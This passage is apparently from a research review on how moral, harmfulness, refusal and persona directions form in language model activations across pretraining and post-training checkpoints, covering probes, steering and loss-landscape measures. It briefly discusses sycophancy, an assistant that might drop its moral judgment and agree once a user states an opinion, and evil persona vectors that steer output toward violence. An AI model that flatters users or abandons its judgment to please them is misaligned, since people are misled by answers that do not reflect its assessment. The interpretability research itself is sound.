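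Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, encountered this problem in 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the random starting weights to the finished Instruct model. They took harmful requests in seven categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation, and harmless requests from a different dataset. For each category, they used the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a probe. The probes' AUC was already very high at step 0, before any training.

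Rewriting the test requests in different vocabulary lowered the early AUC to about 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories, but AUC for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. The results looked sensible only when each harmless request was a harmful one with the dangerous content replaced and the sentence structure kept. On those test sets, AUC started near chance and rose during training. Paraphrasing the harmless requests restored some of the high early scores, probably because the harmful and harmless requests now differed in phrasing.

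They also shuffled the training labels 20 times. The average AUC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But at late checkpoints single runs were sometimes far above or below that, so one shuffled run is not enough of a control.

The easiest safeguard is to run every probe at step 0. If a probe already does well there, it is detecting vocabulary or phrasing, and its accuracy at later checkpoints doesn't show when the model learned anything.

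### Moral words and moral meaning

The pairs with loaded words have the same weakness. Reblitz-Richardson found that a classifier using only weighted word counts separates them with an accuracy of 0.86. The paper therefore adds 200 pairs in which both sentences describe the same act and a milder word or two changes its moral character. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him; in another, a man gives his last loaf to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. The other two constructions vary the consequence of an act and the roles of the people in it. For example, a judge frees either an innocent prisoner or a guilty one in return for a gift.

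Reblitz-Richardson ran these pairs, the loaded-word pairs, and two non-moral sets on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. These checkpoints cover about 76 billion tokens, or 3.5% of the model's pretraining. The onset in the table is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 0.70.

| What differs within a pair | Example | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
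|---|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | betrayed / greeted | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | excellent / terrible | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning that depends on several words | lied to protect / lied to humiliate | about 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | handed the finished report / handed finished the report | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The order of onsets suggests that a model learns moral words first and moral meaning later, but the word-count scores follow exactly the same order, so the later onset could mean only that the several-word pairs are harder to separate. The onset estimates are also rough. Four random splits of the several-word pairs gave onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps, and the other three probes ran only once, so syntax may not have come last.

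A transfer test gives better evidence that the model encodes more than vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three of the four constructions and tested it on the remaining one, which shares almost none of the words that carry the contrast. On the fully trained model, accuracy averaged 0.848, almost the same as the 0.858 it reached when training included every construction. The word-count classifier reached only 0.598. On the role pairs, which were the hardest for the word-count classifier, the probe's transfer accuracy was 0.81.

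The same test on the early checkpoints shows when this ability appeared. Transfer accuracy was 0.55 at step 0, 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000. By then the model had trained on roughly 19 billion tokens, less than 1% of its pretraining.

However, the word-count classifier is a weak baseline for a transfer test, because it treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated and so has nothing to carry over from one construction to another. A trained network gives related words similar vectors, so a probe could transfer just by detecting how unpleasant the words are, without connecting them to the act. The pairs about strangers count against this explanation, because there the less pleasant word, "hungry", marks the better act, and every construction still transferred at 0.80 or above. A baseline built from averaged word vectors would be a fairer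 comparison and would take little work to add.

The plateau at 0.77 is also hard to interpret. A 1B model may be too small to encode these distinctions more clearly, or averaging over tokens may discard the word order that the probe needs. Testing the several-word pairs on a larger model would help distinguish these explanations, but Reblitz-Richardson had not yet run them on Olmo 3 7B.

In an earlier version of the dataset, the probe for liberty and oppression gave unstable results across checkpoints because some supposedly neutral sentences had moral content. The instability went away once Reblitz-Richardson removed them. If one kind of moral distinction seems to form later than the rest, it is worth rereading the dataset's sentences before looking for an explanation in the model.

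### Fragility

Accuracy on the loaded-word pairs reaches about 0.95 at step 4,000 and hardly moves for the remaining 32,000 steps. The encoding might still be changing, because accuracy records which side of the boundary a sentence falls on but not how far away it is. Reblitz-Richardson proposes fragility as a second measure. After training the probe on clean activations, one adds random noise to the test activations and finds the level at which the probe fails:

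$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma : A_\ell(\sigma) < 0.6\}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise (not the logistic function), and $A_\ell(\sigma)$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ with that much noise. The noise levels tested include 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. A layer is fragile if its critical noise $\sigma^*_\ell$ is low.

Suppose every test sentence lies on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of 2. Noise of 1 pushes about 2% of them across, so accuracy is 0.98. Noise of 3 pushes 25% across, and noise of 10 pushes 42% across, reducing accuracy to 0.58. The critical noise is therefore 10. If the distance were 0.5, the critical noise would be 3. Both encodings have a clean accuracy of 1, so only the fragility measure distinguishes them.

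In raw units, average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, so the moral encoding seemed to be becoming more fragile while accuracy stayed flat. In the same units, late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones at step 36,000.

Most of this came from the size of the activations. The typical activation in OLMo 2 1B grows from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise of 0.3 is more than twice the typical activation in an early layer but less than a third of it in a late layer, so early layers look fragile however well they encode the distinction. Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations of every layer at every checkpoint to the same typical size, retrained the probes and added the noise again. The ratio of critical noise between late and early layers fell to about 2. The decline over training disappeared, with average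 critical noise of 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

After the correction, fragility shows much the same pattern over pretraining as accuracy. The encoding formed within a few thousand steps and then changed little by either measure. Reblitz-Richardson still recommends raw units for comparisons within a layer, including between checkpoints. That seems risky, since the decline over training appeared in just such a comparison and vanished with rescaling. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that activation size in Olmo 3 7B varies a lot over pretraining, especially at the start. Rescaling is therefore the safer default whenever the weights differ.

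The stronger case for fragility comes from a fine-tuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on three small collections of text: fairy tales and fables, repeated bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and, as a control, writing by Darwin. The loaded-word probe reached nearly the same peak accuracy for all three (0.74, 0.75 and 0.75). Critical noise, on the corrected scale, was 1.37 for the bare statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. Memorising the statements had made the model's moral encoding somewhat more fragile.

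This experiment gives only weak evidence that stories produce a sturdier moral encoding than statements do. The correction removed about two-thirds of the original gap between fables and statements, leaving a difference of 0.44 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.91), based on one training run per collection. The Darwin collection did about as well as the fables, so moral content does not explain what protected the encoding, and repetition is the more likely cause.

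### How the directions change

A distinction can stay equally easy to read across checkpoints while the direction that encodes it changes. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, a follow-up on the same 37 checkpoints, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six categories in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of human moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The average cosine between the six probe directions measures how closely they align.

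The component shared by the six kinds of moral content was 0.06 at step 0. It rose to 0.31 at step 2,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000 as the six kinds became more similar, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000 as they became slightly less so. Probe accuracy was only 0.87 at step 2,000 and reached 0.97 at step 5,000, so most of the shared component was in place before accuracy peaked.

Reblitz-Richardson built a matched set of probes for non-moral distinctions, including tense, topic and sentiment, to test whether any six probes would overlap as much. In the fully trained model, their average cosine was 0.013, compared with 0.26 for the moral directions. The shared component may still reflect emotional charge rather than morality, because sentences about betrayal or cruelty are also upsetting. The study did not include a set of emotional but non-moral distinctions, which would be needed to separate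 the two.

An earlier run of this analysis showed spikes at every 5,000th step because the probes were run in batches without a fixed random seed. Such spikes could easily be mistaken for sudden reorganisations of the model's moral concepts, but they disappeared once Reblitz-Richardson set a fixed seed.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared Olmo 3 7B's moral directions at each checkpoint with those of the base model at the end of pretraining. The cosine similarity was 0.869 at step 1,000, after about 4 billion tokens, and rose to 0.999 by the end of pretraining, before SFT rotated the directions. The final value would be close to 1 in any case because it compares checkpoints that are close together in training. The early value is more surprising, but some of that agreement may again come from vocabulary, since a probe for moral content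 in this study was 100% accurate at every checkpoint.

Persona vectors changed much more. These are the trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract after 0.22% of pretraining. Each checkpoint continued stories about Alex, with a prompt that described him as either evil or kind. A second language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended trait. The persona vector for evil is the difference between the average activations for the evil and kind continuations. They made similar vectors for sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

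The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. Their direction changed fastest early in pretraining and then settled. Cruelty for its own sake also became more common in the evil stories as pretraining went on. Each checkpoint generated its own stories, so differences in the text may explain part of the change in direction. The moral directions in the Olmo 3 study came from fixed sentences, which probably explains some of the gap between 0.3 and 0.869.

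An early vector with a low cosine can still be useful. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors from a single checkpoint, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The vectors had cosines below 0.5 with each other, but all three made the model's output more evil. Several quite different directions can apparently affect the same trait.

### Steering later models with early directions

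To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the persona vector, $\mu$ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model they are steering, and $c$ sets the strength. Scaling by $\mu$ avoids the problem that affected raw fragility, because a given $c$ is the same relative push at every checkpoint.

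Steering can change the model's output substantially even at 21 billion tokens. Given a prompt about how Alex would deal with competitors in business, the checkpoint wrote without steering that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector, it wrote that he would have to kill them. Random vectors of the same size and vectors built from the same stories with shuffled labels had almost no effect, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. The traits developed at different rates, with the evil vector close to full strength by about 12 billion tokens and the humour vector still weak at the end of pretraining.

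Vectors from early pretraining also steered the finished Instruct model, so post-training had not replaced the directions formed in pretraining, though it changed how strongly they worked. SFT weakened only the impolite vector. DPO weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors, and the later reinforcement learning had little further effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues link this to the preference for harmless answers in the DPO data. But they measured how much the model's behavior changes when a vector is added. A model can respond less to the sycophantic vector and still flatter its users, so the drop at DPO is not evidence that Olmo 3 became less sycophantic in ordinary use.

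The results mostly held for Apertus 8B, a multilingual model trained on different data. Persona vectors already worked at its earliest public checkpoint, but that checkpoint comes at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, which is too late to confirm the very early date. Post-training generally weakened the vectors less than in Olmo 3, but evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus Instruct model. Whether early directions survive post-training therefore depends on the trait and the model.

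Qian and colleagues had found something similar in Amber. They computed a direction for truthfulness from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to AmberChat, the conversational model built on Amber. This raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.37 to 0.68. A direction taken from AmberChat itself raised it to 0.66. Adding the halfway checkpoint's direction also had side effects, including a fall from 0.54 to 0.50 on a test of stereotyping.

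The harmfulness directions of Pace and colleagues took longer to become useful. The team used directions from different checkpoints to steer the Olmo 3 Instruct model and counted how often it refused requests. Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make its output incoherent and did not control refusals reliably, even after rescaling. Those from about step 100,000 onward (7% of the way through pretraining) had modest but predictable effects, and those from post-training checkpoints worked much better.

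This is compatible with the persona result at 0.22%. The harmfulness directions came from requests the model read, while the persona vectors came from text it wrote, and refusing a request is a different outcome from writing a cruel story. The steering test used only six checkpoints, so its date is also very approximate. But the 0.22% result doesn't show when morally relevant directions in general become effective. A persona vector for evil mainly separates two ways of writing a character. Predicting fiction requires writing convincing villains, which a model could do well without being good at judging real acts.

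### From an available distinction to a verdict

A probe may detect information in the activations that the network doesn't use to produce its answer. In the two versions of the cookie story, the cookies for the friend with the nut allergy contain either peanuts or chocolate chips. At some checkpoint, a probe might separate the two versions perfectly even though the log-odds of "wrong" are the same for both, which would mean that the verdict doesn't depend on the moral difference encoded in the activations.

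Zhao reports causal evidence that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. In their steering test, Pace and colleagues made the Instruct model refuse nearly everything at some strengths by pushing its activations toward harmfulness, but pushing them away from it reduced refusals only modestly from the usual 31%. Harmfulness appears to be one of several things that can trigger a refusal. Reblitz-Richardson argues that a refusal may draw on only a small part of the moral content a model represents.

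Probing and intervention can also identify different layers. In an exploratory test on the final pretraining checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the probe did best at layer 10, while interventions on moral content changed the output most at layer 0. Reblitz-Richardson treats this as a lead for future work because the best probe layer varied with the random seed and the test had no control for interventions on other kinds of content.

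A checkpoint study can test directly whether the model uses a distinction in its verdict. For the cookie story, one would run both versions through the same checkpoint, replace the activations at the ingredient in one version with those from the other, and measure the log-odds of "wrong" again. If the log-odds move toward those of the other version, the checkpoint is using information stored at the ingredient. As a control, one would replace the activations at an irrelevant word, such as the colour of the plate. Running this test and a probe at every checkpoint would show when the probe can first separate the versions and when the verdict first depends on the difference. None of the pretraining studies here has measured both for verdicts on right and wrong.

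A probe that fails to find a distinction at step 1,000 doesn't prove that the distinction is absent, because the network may encode it in a form that no single direction captures. Probes also find only the distinctions that somebody thought to write sentences for, a limit that measures of the loss landscape don't have.

The early dates rule out one simple version of the drift account, in which the model learned from raters to tell betrayal from a greeting. OLMo 2 1B could tell sentences like these apart after about 2 billion tokens, long before any preference tuning. The dates don't otherwise support one account over the other, because both are consistent with moral distinctions starting to form in pretraining.

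## Measuring how post-training changes moral representations

Post-training starts from a network that can already separate betrayal from a greeting. It might sharpen that distinction, blur it, or leave it alone and change only the model's answers. Probe accuracy can't show which of these happened in Olmo 3, because it was already 100% before SFT and could not rise. Researchers learn more by checking whether the moral direction points the same way after training, how well it separates labelled text, and whether pushing the activations along it changes the model's answers.

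### Building and comparing moral directions

Most of these studies compute the direction as a difference of means, subtracting the average activations on a contrasting set of texts. The contrasting set determines what the direction means. If that set consists of neutral sentences, the direction captures moral content along with anything else those sentences lack, such as distress.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter contrast, subtracting scenes in which someone merely breaks a social convention. The aim was to find separate directions for five of the categories of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each category had a little over 200 one-sentence scenes in the same style. In one care scene, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. The contrast scenes also describe someone breaking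 a rule, so the care direction should reflect cruelty more than rule-breaking in general.

In Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral foundations, the similarity between probe directions depended heavily on the neutral sentences used for contrast. The directions of its six probes for non-moral distinctions, such as tense and topic, barely overlapped when every sentence had its own matched neutral version. When all six concepts shared one pool of 40 neutral statements, the average cosine between the directions was 0.53, because the pool added a common component to each one. A shared pool could make moral directions look related in the same way.

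To compare two checkpoints, a researcher runs the same texts through both, builds a direction in each, and takes the cosine. An angle is often easier to picture:

$$\theta = \arccos(0.757) \approx 41^\circ$$

Unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so two directions 41 degrees apart are still strongly similar. This comparison only works between models from the same lineage, because post-training adjusts the base model's weights and the entries of the residual stream probably keep most of their roles. Llama and Qwen don't share a base model, so a cosine between their care directions would be meaningless.

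### Seven base models and their assistants

Yu and colleagues tested 14 models, made up of seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and the assistant built on each. They built the directions separately in each model, then ran Reddit posts with human moral labels through it. A post's score is its projection onto the direction, $s = v \cdot h$, with $v$ scaled to length 1. For each foundation, they measured how far the scores of posts with that label differed from the scores of non-moral posts:

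$$\widetilde{W} = \frac{W_1(A, B)}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the two sets of scores. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the scores in $A$ must move to reproduce the distribution of $B$. $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a set. If both distributions have the same shape, the result is the gap between their averages in standard deviations.

All five foundations were separable in all seven base models, with values from 0.16 to 0.71. This supports the conclusion that pretraining is enough to produce these distinctions, but the separations are modest. If the scores are normally distributed, a post with the moral label outscores a non-moral post about 69% of the time at a value of 0.71, and about 55% of the time at 0.16. Yu and colleagues also took each value from the layer with the widest gap, which makes it somewhat too large. But Reddit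 posts are a hard test for directions derived from one-sentence scenes.

Post-training affected the models differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation for care rose by 0.35. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five foundations became harder to separate. These comparisons use the base model's best layer, which may not be the assistant's best, so they can understate the assistant's separation. Llama and Mistral showed gains despite this. The choice of layer may partly explain the losses in Qwen, although the Qwen2.5 assistants' own best layers were also typically no better than those of the base models.

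The directions also became more consistent across layers in Llama. Moral posts should score higher than non-moral ones, but in the 8B base model they scored lower in 33% of layers on average. In the 8B assistant, that share fell to 4%. In the 70B model, it fell from 25% to 3%, even though the model's best separations hardly changed.

### Steering along a moral direction

To test whether these directions influence the model's answers, Yu and colleagues steered the model with them, much as in the persona-vector experiments. They shifted the activation at the last token of each prompt along a direction by $\rho$ times the average activation length at that layer, with the strength $\rho$ ranging from −0.2 to 0.2. The prompts were items from a psychological questionnaire about moral foundations, which the model rated from 1 to 5. The researchers computed the average rating from the probabilities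 of the five digits.

In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings moved roughly in proportion to $\rho$ and in the expected direction. The slope in the table is the change in rating per unit of $\rho$. In the 11 models tested, the same pushes lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by at most 2.25 percentage points, so the change in ratings doesn't seem to come from general damage to the model.

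| Model | Change in separation after post-training | Change in steering slope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Care +0.35 | 0.41 to 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | Sanctity +0.25 | 0.13 to 2.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No foundation changed by more than 0.14 | Rose |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five fell, by 0.09 to 0.34 | Fell to between a half and a quarter |
| Larger Qwen models | Mostly smaller declines | Fell to between a half and a quarter |

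At $\rho = 0.2$, a slope of 1.42 changes a rating by 0.28 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.08 points in the base model. The two columns mostly agree, which makes it more likely that post-training weakened the moral directions in the Qwen models.

However, for each foundation the researchers chose the layer where steering worked best among those with a clean linear response. With dozens of layers to choose from, some unrelated directions might also pass this test, so a good control would be to steer with random directions and select their layers the same way. Another limitation is that the questionnaire covers general priorities, such as how much loyalty matters, and a model's ratings may not predict how it judges a particular betrayal.

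A more basic limit is that steering shows a direction can change the model's answers, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. Testing this requires removing the direction, or swapping it between two inputs, and checking whether the answer changes. Reblitz-Richardson tried removal on OLMo 2 7B in the study of moral foundations. Removing one foundation's direction mainly affected the text the model wrote about that foundation. Reblitz-Richardson calls this result preliminary because the test did not include random directions for comparison.

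Yu and colleagues also looked for finer structure using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many thousands of narrower features. In the Llama-3.1-8B assistant, the care direction overlapped with separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. The features matched fairness and loyalty best in the base model, but matched care and sanctity best in the assistant. Yu and colleagues interpret this as rewiring by post-training. But the two autoencoders came from different groups and were trained on different data, which could explain some of the shift.

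### A single turn in Olmo 3

Finding which stage of post-training changed a direction in a model's activations requires checkpoints between the base model and the finished assistant. In a study of refusal, Reblitz-Richardson followed Olmo 3 7B through 25 checkpoints, from early pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. The study used three moral directions, one each from stories about everyday actions, fables, and the everyday statements in ETHICS. These directions span a three-dimensional subspace of the activations.

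These directions had settled by the end of pretraining. SFT then reduced their cosine similarity with the final pretraining directions from 0.999 to 0.757, a turn of about 40 degrees. DPO left it at 0.757, and it stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 at every reinforcement learning checkpoint. Preference tuning therefore hardly moved the moral directions, although many who write about sycophancy have attributed drift to that stage.

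Reblitz-Richardson describes the change as a single rigid rotation, meaning that the directions turned together and kept their positions relative to each other. A cosine between checkpoints can't show this. Calibration figures in the same paper are better evidence. They give the length of each direction's projection onto the plane of the other two, where 1 would mean the direction lies entirely within the plane. The lengths were 0.54, 0.66 and 0.57 in the base model and 0.52, 0.64 and 0.56 in the Instruct model, so the arrangement barely changed.

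The rotation may not be related to morality. SFT changes how the network processes all kinds of text, so the directions for tense or topic may also have rotated by 40 degrees. Measuring the rotation of a matched set of non-moral directions would settle this. If they rotated just as far, the change in the moral directions would be a general side effect of fine-tuning.

### The refusal direction

The refusal direction, by contrast, seems to be mostly new in post-training. Reblitz-Richardson built it from the difference between requests that the Instruct model refused and requests that it answered, using the activations at the last marker before the reply. The base model's direction came from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. This is still above chance, since 95% of random directions with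 a similar distribution stayed below 0.070. Across 13 checkpoints from late pretraining, the base model's direction stabilized without getting closer to the later refusal direction.

The refusal and moral directions, however, come from different places in the text. The moral directions are averages over the words of a sentence, while the refusal direction comes from a chat marker that may have been rare in the base model's training data. Other directions measured at that marker might also have a low cosine between the base model and the assistant. Measuring a topic direction there in both models would show how much of the difference is specific to refusal.

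*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. It compared the base model with Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and Meta's assistant. A probe trained on the base model to distinguish true from false statements worked about as well on the two later models as their own probes did, with differences of less than four percentage points on six datasets. The base model's truth direction also steered the later models as well as their own directions did.

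The base model's refusal direction did not transfer as reliably. When Du and colleagues added it to Meta's assistant, the assistant refused 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% when they added the assistant's own direction. Adding the base direction to the Tülu 3 checkpoint produced 85% refusals. The Tülu 3 direction produced 98% refusals in Meta's assistant, although the two models come from separate post-training runs. Their common base model or similar safety data may have led both to much the same refusal direction.

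Reblitz-Richardson also asked whether Olmo 3's refusals depend on its moral judgments. A judgment direction, built from activations just before approving and disapproving answers, had a cosine of 0.10 with the refusal direction. But activations at that position vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, where the cosine between unrelated directions can easily reach 0.4. Two unrelated directions might therefore have a cosine of 0.10, so this result doesn't show that the model actively separates judgment from refusal.

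A swapping experiment by Reblitz-Richardson is more informative. It took pairs of similar inputs with opposite outcomes, copied activations from one to the other, and measured how far the model's internal signals for refusal and judgment moved. Copying only the 16 main moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgment but only 24% of that on refusal. Random directions had almost no effect. Judgment in the Instruct model therefore draws on the moral content that survived SFT, while refusal seems to draw on much less of it. The evidence for that difference is weak, because the interval for the gap included zero in a related comparison on the same data.

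Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. Its refusal and judgment directions had a cosine of 0.08, but copying the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Two directions can be nearly at right angles and still depend on the same moral information. A low cosine between the refusal and judgment directions is therefore poor evidence that a model's refusals don't depend on its moral distinctions.

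### Selective rewiring or one rotation?

Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires the moral structure from pretraining, strengthening some foundations and weakening others. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training rotates this structure once and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Much of the apparent conflict between these conclusions comes from the measures used.

The separation measure can't detect a rotation. If a model's activations and its care direction turn together, every post keeps the same score. Cosine can't detect a change in separation, because the direction can stay the same while the two groups of posts move closer together along it. Suppose care posts are 0.40 standard deviations from non-moral posts in a base model, and SFT then turns the care direction by 40 degrees and widens the gap to 0.75. Yu and colleagues would correctly report a gain of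 0.35, and Reblitz-Richardson would correctly report a cosine of 0.77.

The labels may also contribute. The Olmo 3 study contrasted moral text with neutral text, so a stronger care direction and a weaker authority direction could partly cancel out in its results. Differences between the models must also matter, since Yu and colleagues found opposite changes in Llama and Qwen using the same method. Olmo 3 could resemble Llama-3.1-70B, where separation hardly changed.

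Researchers could test these explanations without training new models. They could apply the separation measure to Olmo 3's checkpoints for each moral foundation and compute cosines for the Llama and Qwen pairs. They could also use the Tülu 3 checkpoints to check whether another post-training recipe for Llama produces a gain in care like the one in Meta's assistant, and at which stage.

### Do the moral foundations form two clusters?

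In Moral Foundations Theory, care and fairness are "individualizing" concerns, which protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" concerns, which hold groups together. If language models learned this division from human writing, the directions for concerns of the same type should be more alike than the directions for concerns of different types.

Reblitz-Richardson found no significant split of this kind in OLMo 2 1B, counting liberty as a third individualizing concern. However, the test could not have found one, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. Even if the predicted division had ranked first, the p-value would have been 0.10. Its actual rank is more informative, and it was never higher than fourth at any layer. Care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different clusters, were the pair grouped together most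 often, at 10 of 16 layers.

Yu and colleagues didn't find the two clusters either. In 12 of their 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity stood apart from the other foundations. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14. Yu and colleagues cite survey research in which the two clusters don't appear consistently across human cultures, so their absence from a language model is perhaps not very surprising.

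The theory's division reappears in only one of their steering experiments. They steered each model from authority toward care and gave it a different questionnaire, on ten basic human values. The theory predicts that concern for others should rise and attachment to tradition and conformity should fall. The changes had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases (76%), but this overstates the evidence because two of the six outcomes were averages that included some of the others. Political self-description moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models. The experiment also used just two foundations, so it can show that care and authority shift answers in opposite directions, but not that loyalty and sanctity belong with authority.

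The studies mostly agree about the clusters but disagree about where care and sanctity belong, since the two regularly pair together in one study and are separate outliers in the other. The choice of text could easily explain this. When Reblitz-Richardson used the same model and method to build directions for the same foundation from two different datasets, the cosines between them were only 0.07 to 0.21. One dataset had just five scenes per foundation, which makes its directions noisy, but these cosines are still far below the 0.757 that remained after SFT in Olmo 3. Changing the test sentences between checkpoints could therefore look like a much larger moral change than the one post-training causes.

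The method of building directions matters less, but not negligibly. Probe directions and difference-of-means directions from the same sentences had cosines of about 0.7.

The foundations may also be more prominent in the researchers' labels than in the model. When Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group OLMo 2 7B's activations for moral sentences without labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model can distinguish care from loyalty, but that distinction isn't the main way it organises moral text.

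### What a preserved distinction implies

If reasoned consolidation is correct, the distinctions from pretraining should survive, since post-training could then connect them more reliably to verdicts and explanations. But they could also survive if the model drifts toward rater approval. In the story about cookies for a friend with a nut allergy, an assistant might still represent the peanut version as harmful but answer "acceptable" once the user says so. Its answer would no longer depend on its moral direction, even though that direction would look the same as before.

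A stronger distinction is no easier to interpret. Care became more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, which could mean that the assistant became more sensitive to suffering, or that raters liked answers that sounded caring. Weaker directions, as in Qwen2.5-7B, would count against consolidation only if verdicts also became less responsive to the relevant facts. If a distinction disappeared, it would be hard to defend consolidation for the verdicts that rely on it, but neither study found such a case.

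The swapping experiment comes closest to testing whether the model still uses the distinction in its verdicts, but it covered only finished assistants and did not include a user's opinion in the prompt. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would need to be run on the base model, after SFT and after DPO, with and without the user's opinion. If the moral directions still separate the two versions of the story at each checkpoint, but affect the verdict less and less when the user's opinion is included, then the model has kept the distinction but uses it less in its answers.

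## Detecting developmental stages from the loss landscape

To study the loss landscape, researchers measure how far a checkpoint's weights can move before its predictions get worse, and look for points in training where this distance changes. Unlike probing, this doesn't require them to choose a distinction first. Kendiukhov uses "developmental interpretability" for any study of how mechanisms form during training. More narrowly, the term refers to this loss-landscape approach, which relies on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

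### The local learning coefficient

Picture the loss as a height above every possible setting of the weights. A trained checkpoint $w^*$ lies near the bottom of a valley. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, describe the valley by its volume. Let the loss exceed its minimum by a small amount $\epsilon$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights that stay within this allowance. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

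$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant. (The full formula sometimes has an extra logarithmic factor.) The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has one weight and its loss is $w^2$. The loss is at most $\epsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 long. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 16 divides the length of the first interval by 4, but the second only by 2.

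A steeper valley such as $100w^2$ has a shorter interval but the same exponent. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes 0. Contributions from independent weights add up, so a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has a coefficient of 1. A low coefficient means the weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss much, and in that sense the network's solution is simple.

The theory also gives a reason to expect stages. In Bayesian learning from $n$ examples, the favoured region of weights is roughly the one with the lowest value of

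$$n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss. With few examples, a simple but inaccurate solution can win. As $n$ grows, the first term matters more, and the preference can switch suddenly to a more accurate and more complex solution. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for one such pair of solutions in a tiny network. Between them the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048 and the coefficient rises from 7 to 8.5, because the second solution fixes three more parameters. Ordinary training is not Bayesian learning, however, so for language models this is only an analogy.

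### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the checkpoint and average the rise in loss:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}_w L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\,\big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_w$ is over random weights $w$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\big)$$

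Here $n\beta$ sets the strength of the sampler's pull toward low loss, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of its pull toward the checkpoint. With $\gamma = 0$, the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ for $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$, so the estimator returns exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

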